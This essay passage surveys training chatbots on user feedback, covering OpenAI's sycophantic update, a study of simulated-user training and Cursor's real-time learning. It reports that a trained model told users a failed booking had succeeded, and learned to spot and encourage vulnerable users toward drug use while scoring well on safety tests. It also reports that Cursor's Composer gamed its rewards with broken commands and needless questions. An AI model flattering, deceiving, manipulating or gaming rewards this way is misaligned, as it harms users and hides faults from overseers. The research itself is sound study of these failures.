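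Before launching the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were good, as were those of the company's standard evaluations, though none of these evaluations tested specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because the test results were good, and later called this "the wrong call".

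OpenAI included thumbs ratings in both the training target and the launch metric, as Meta did with hearts. If users give more thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and an A/B test that counts them will show an improvement. The testers' opinions were the only evidence that didn't depend on what users liked at the moment or on a fixed set of tests. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such opinions, even when A/B tests look good.

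A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. OpenAI staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning by the company's own tests, so the method mainly improved how much people liked the answers.

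ChatGPT asks users to choose between two replies, so their choices are deliberate judgments. YouTube's engineers had thought direct questions too expensive to ask on a large scale, but a chatbot with 500 million weekly users can collect many answers even if only a small fraction of people respond. Low volume is therefore a weaker objection to direct questions for ChatGPT than it was for YouTube. Asking doesn't remove the problem of flattery, though, since users can choose the more flattering of two replies as easily as they can tap a thumbs-up.

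OpenAI remained interested in these signals after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that in early December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff about improving ChatGPT. According to the Journal, the memo referred to user signals of this kind.

### Training on users who can be fooled

About six months before the rollback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that optimizing for user feedback could have much worse results than flattery. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on several rounds of positive and negative feedback from simulated users, as a company might with real users.

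In one setting, the model tried to book travel for a user, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave worse feedback when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some gave better feedback when the model encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

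A company that checked average behavior would probably miss this manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training reduced the harmful behavior only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

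The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The researchers had also written the vulnerable users' gullibility or dependence into the background that the chatbot saw. The experiments therefore don't establish how many real people would respond like this, or how easily a chatbot could identify them. They show that a chatbot trained on user feedback can learn to identify such people if they exist and can be recognized from what they say. OpenAI's experience makes it easy to believe that they exist.

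### Learning from what users type next

Chatbot users rarely click a thumb or a heart, but they often react in words. Someone who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" is trying to get a better chart, not to rate the chatbot, so the message is a behavioral signal. It is more informative than a click because the company can learn from it what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS, and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

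Praise was a questionable training signal. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite 20,000 replies that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewrites.

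For the Vicuna model trained on WildChat conversations, showing the complaint to the rewriter raised the score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On a test of longer, more detailed requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 Vicuna scored before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may give less weight to clear instructions.

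Both tests used another language model as the judge. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that using such judges hides the value of feedback. They planted errors in good answers, such as reversing a cause and its effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the complaint and 43% without it, while a large one fixed 96% and 86%. They repeated the comparison with complaints from real conversations. When only the version written with the complaint addressed it, an AI judge preferred that version 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one.

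The results with planted errors are convincing. The results from real conversations are less convincing, because "dealing with the problem" there means doing what the complaint asked, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. People who checked the AI's verdicts agreed with them only slightly more often than chance would predict. The experiments also measured how well a model can repair one reply, whereas Liu and colleagues were trying to teach a model to give better replies to other people. Much feedback doesn't apply to other people. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software classified only 48% of the feedback it found as applicable to everybody with the same question.

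Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for a signal that users give without typing. They observe that clicks, which helped improve search engines and recommenders, are rare in chats. Their website recorded mouse movements, and eye movements through a webcam, while 59 paid workers put questions to pairs of chatbots and chose the better answers. Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time. One that also used the recordings reached 64%. Most of the gain came from the mouse data, since people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

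That figure is probably too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those on which they then tested the model. The workers also had to judge every answer before going on, which ordinary users don't, and this may have changed how they read. Even if the signal holds up, the method first needs deliberate judgments, because the workers' stated choices were the only basis for interpreting their mouse movements.

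### Coding tools and the edits people keep

Programmers give a chatbot company better behavioral evidence than most users do, because they either keep or discard the code it writes. Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, converts its users' actions into rewards and trains on them almost continuously. It first used this "real-time RL" for Tab, its autocomplete feature, and then for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. The rewards depend on, for example, whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, according to Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's description to March 2026.

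Cursor comes closest to the way Yahoo ran its front page, because its live system learns from each batch of responses and goes straight back to users. According to a summary on daily.dev, the method made edits to users' code 2.28% more likely to last and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. These measures are the same signals that Composer trained on, so they have the same weakness as Meta's hearts. But a kept edit is better evidence than a heart, because a programmer has to work with the code afterward and has good reason to remove it if it fails. Even so, a hidden mistake can stay in a program for months.

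Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. It issued broken commands when a working one might have earned a penalty, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because a question contains no edit for the user to reject. By contrast, models trained on thumbs ratings at Meta had undervalued clarifying questions, because users saved their thumbs-up for the final answer.
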